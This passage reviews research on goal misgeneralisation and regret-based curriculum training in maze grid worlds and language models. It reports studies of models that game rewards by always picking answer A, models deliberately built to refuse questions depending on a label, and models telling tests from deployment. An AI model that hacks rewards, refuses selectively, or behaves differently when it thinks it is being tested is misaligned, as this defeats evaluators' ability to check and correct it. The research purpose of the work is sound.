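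The weights can depend on the policy, so the bound also holds against an adversary who studies the finished agent before choosing the distribution. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under every distribution has regret of at most ε in each environment, because a distribution can put all its weight on one environment.

These theorems do not show that regret-based training is easier to get right, because the second theorem's condition on ε is much harder to meet. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 in the separating environments when α = 0.001, ordinary training would have to come within 0.00001 of the best average return. The second theorem assumes that training has brought regret down to 0.01 everywhere, and most of its conclusion follows from that assumption. Experiments would have to show whether real algorithms can do this.

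The guarantee weakens if neither side plays perfectly. If the teacher's choice of environments has a regret within δ of the highest, the bound becomes ε + δ. If the teacher misses the separating mazes altogether, δ can be close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

The other extension covers agents that cannot see everything about their environment. The bound then grows by the gap between the highest unavoidable regret and the unavoidable regret in deployment. This gap is large in the earlier T-maze example, where learning stalled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the series of games that Beukman and colleagues proposed could close it.

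### Three grid worlds

To test the theory, they built three kinds of maze on a 13-by-13 grid.

| World | Typical training maze | Separating maze | Separating share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish in separate random places | About 1% |
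| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the cheese or the dish ends the run, but only the cheese earns a reward. In Keys and Chests, each chest the mouse opens earns a reward and uses up one key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but when chests are scarce, a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time on detours to extra keys.

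The share α ranged from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomisation with two UED algorithms, robust PLR and ACCEL, and tested the trained agents on separating mazes. Each UED algorithm used one of two regret estimates, both of which subtract the agent's current average return from a benchmark. The sampled estimate uses the highest return achieved in that maze during training, while the exact estimate uses the highest possible return, which a separate program computes. In the cheese worlds, this program finds the shortest path, and in Keys and Chests it checks 21,600 possible orders of collecting the objects.

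Below the shares in the table, agents trained by domain randomisation did well in typical mazes but badly in separating ones, where they went to the corner, picked up the dish or hoarded keys. They had therefore learned the wrong goal, rather than just failing to learn the task. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent the problem, so the necessary share varies a good deal between tasks.

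Regret-based training usually needed far fewer separating mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, both UED algorithms succeeded at α = 0.01 with either estimate. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three worlds at every positive α tested. At α = 0.00001, the random generator would have produced only about 16 separating mazes in a full run in the cheese worlds (200 million training steps, at 128 steps per maze). ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but never the cheese or the dish, so it could only find a few of these mazes and fill its buffer with variations on them.

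The UED runs took about twice as long as domain randomisation, because they also tested the agent in mazes without training it there. Extra training time explains only part of UED's advantage. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued beyond 200 million steps. When separating mazes were rarer, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most UED methods did after 200 million.

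They also tried a teacher that selects for the lowest return instead of the highest regret, in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. For most values of α in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the mazes in this teacher's buffer had cheese the mouse could not reach, compared with 18% of randomly generated typical mazes. The agents did badly even in typical mazes, which supports the earlier argument for subtracting the best achievable return.

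### Which goal the agent learns

The first theorem shows that average-return training permits the wrong goal, but not that the agent will learn it. That also depends on which goal is easier to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent received six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish more prominent. With one copy of each, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at small α. The extra copies made domain randomisation much more likely to fail but had little effect on the UED methods.

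Brown and Young (2026) studied this more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents were trained on one object and then on another. Each agent was then given a choice between two objects, for 276 different pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. After training on the second object, agents also kept some preference for features of the first, even if the second object lacked those features. A teacher that introduces separating environments late in training may therefore have to undo a goal the agent has already learned, as well as teach a new one.

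### Where regret-based training failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the sampled estimate did worse than domain randomisation. The likely reason is that an agent rarely opens all three chests by luck when chests are scarce, so the highest return so far is a poor guide to the best possible one. Suppose the best return is 2.9 in two mazes:

| Maze | Highest return so far | Current average | Sampled regret | True regret |
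|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating, few chests | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Typical, many chests | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A teacher using the sampled estimate would choose the typical maze, even though the agent has much more to learn from the other one. ACCEL can then make the mistake worse by filling its buffer with variations on typical mazes. The exact estimate avoids this problem, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* calls exact regret intractable in complex environments. The strongest grid-world results therefore depend on information that designers of more realistic systems would usually lack.

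Even successful agents may be weak against an adversary who has seen them. The main scores are averages over 256 randomly generated mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also took one trained agent for each method and value of α and tested it with the cheese in 122 different positions in the same maze. Agents from the more advanced methods generally coped with more positions, but some still did badly at certain positions, and an adversary would put the cheese in one of these.

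### When no training environment separates the goals

At α = 0, even perfect training on average return can produce an agent with the wrong goal, because going to the corner earns the same return as going to the cheese. The second theorem still applies only if the teacher can choose separating environments that the training generator never produces. Robust PLR cannot choose such environments because it only replays mazes from that generator, and neither can ACCEL if its edits leave the cheese in place.

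A version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese at random did prevent goal misgeneralisation at α = 0. With this approach, designers don't need to guess which proxy the agent might learn, but they do have to let the teacher move the cheese. If they don't think to do this, regret scores won't reveal the problem.

Partial variation in the cheese's position can also help. In another experiment, the separating mazes in training had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. The UED methods sometimes generalised correctly, but domain randomisation did badly for every size of square. The theorem does not cover this result, because the test mazes lay outside the set that the teacher could use.

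In some cases, nobody can supply a correct reward in the separating environments. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider a system that answers questions about things its developers cannot observe. It could learn to report what it believes, or to give the answer human evaluators would judge true. They prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the training feedback is correct.

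A regret-maximising teacher does not solve this problem. Suppose a weather system sees signs that a wind gauge has jammed, but the evaluators trust the gauge. The honest answer now differs from the one the evaluators would accept, so this case separates the goal of answering honestly from the goal of giving accepted answers. But the evaluators would reward the wrong answer, so the honest system would appear to have high regret.

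### The reward and the modelled set

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in separating environments, though they acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. An error that affects one maze in 1,000 has little influence on average return. But if the faulty reward is given for standing in the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that goes to the cheese will have high measured regret in those mazes. The teacher will then select them often and train the mouse to go to the corner.

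Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose using many separate requirements instead of one reward. Each requirement has its own loss, its own data and a threshold for acceptable loss, so better steering on empty roads cannot make up for hitting obstacles. The designer trains on some requirements and tests on others. The simplest version of their test measures the average squared amount by which a model's losses exceed the thresholds, and compares this average between the new requirements and the training ones. Estimating the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 new requirements with ten examples each, plus as many fresh examples from the training requirements.

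This could catch a wrong goal that a single reward misses. But the guarantee assumes the new requirements are i.i.d. draws, so it does not cover an adversary who picks a requirement the model violates.

An agent with a small regret can also do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that comparing an agent with the best possible policy does not show whether it leaves people better or worse off. Suppose the best possible return is 1. If people would get 0.995 without any agent, then an agent with a regret of 0.01 does harm. If they would get only 0.2, an agent with a regret of 0.5 is still useful. They therefore use the outcome without an agent as the threshold for harm. They judge how catastrophic a harmful outcome is by how far it falls towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences, such as a Minecraft world of randomly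 placed blocks.

The most serious limit is that the second theorem covers only environments the teacher can use. A mouse that goes to the cheese in every simulated maze, and to the corner everywhere else, has zero regret in training. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that do something similar.

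They first taught a model to imitate two characters, each about half the time. Alice answers questions labelled "A" and refuses those labelled "B", while Bob does the reverse. Only the labels differ between the two sets of questions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to the "A" questions only. Accuracy on those rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the "B" questions fell from 40% to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. In another version, the labels were years, and training on tasks from 2025 and then 2026 did not improve performance on tasks from 2027. A teacher that could only choose past tasks would have the same problem.

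Barzdukas and colleagues present these models as proof that such failures are possible, not as evidence that they are common. A regret-maximising teacher with access to both labels would quickly find the refusals, unless the model could tell real use from training and refused only in real use. Leading models can already often tell tests from deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI will also make better teachers, which could find or build rarer separating environments. It is unclear whether teachers will improve at this faster than models improve at recognising tests.

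### Tests on larger models

Goal misgeneralisation also occurs in language models without such deliberate preparation. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The correct answer was always option A, so α was zero and choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 problems with the answers shuffled.

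A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. The same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 82% accuracy to 31%. Size alone did not determine which models failed, but the larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models still worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters did this on 19% of problems according to a check of the final number in its reasoning, and on 66% when another language model judged the reasoning. The true rate is uncertain, but both measures were close to zero in the same model after training on shuffled answers.

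Mishra and colleagues then continued training on shuffled answers for 200 steps. Only some models recovered. In two of three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of 50 questions from other subjects. This fits Brown and Young's finding that early goals persist, and suggests that it is better to include separating cases from the start.

They did not try regret-based training. It would probably work in this example if the teacher could reorder the options, but so would simply shuffling them. A more informative test would use a proxy that the designers had not identified, and that differs from the intended goal only in cases too rare for ordinary training to correct the mistake.

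The closest existing method for language models may be the one in *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026). After each stage of training on grid puzzles, the model receives a summary of its failures and redesigns the program that generates its next training environments. The method does not estimate regret. It responds to observed failures, so it could correct a wrong goal only if the validation puzzles already included some where that goal and the intended one lead to different behaviour.
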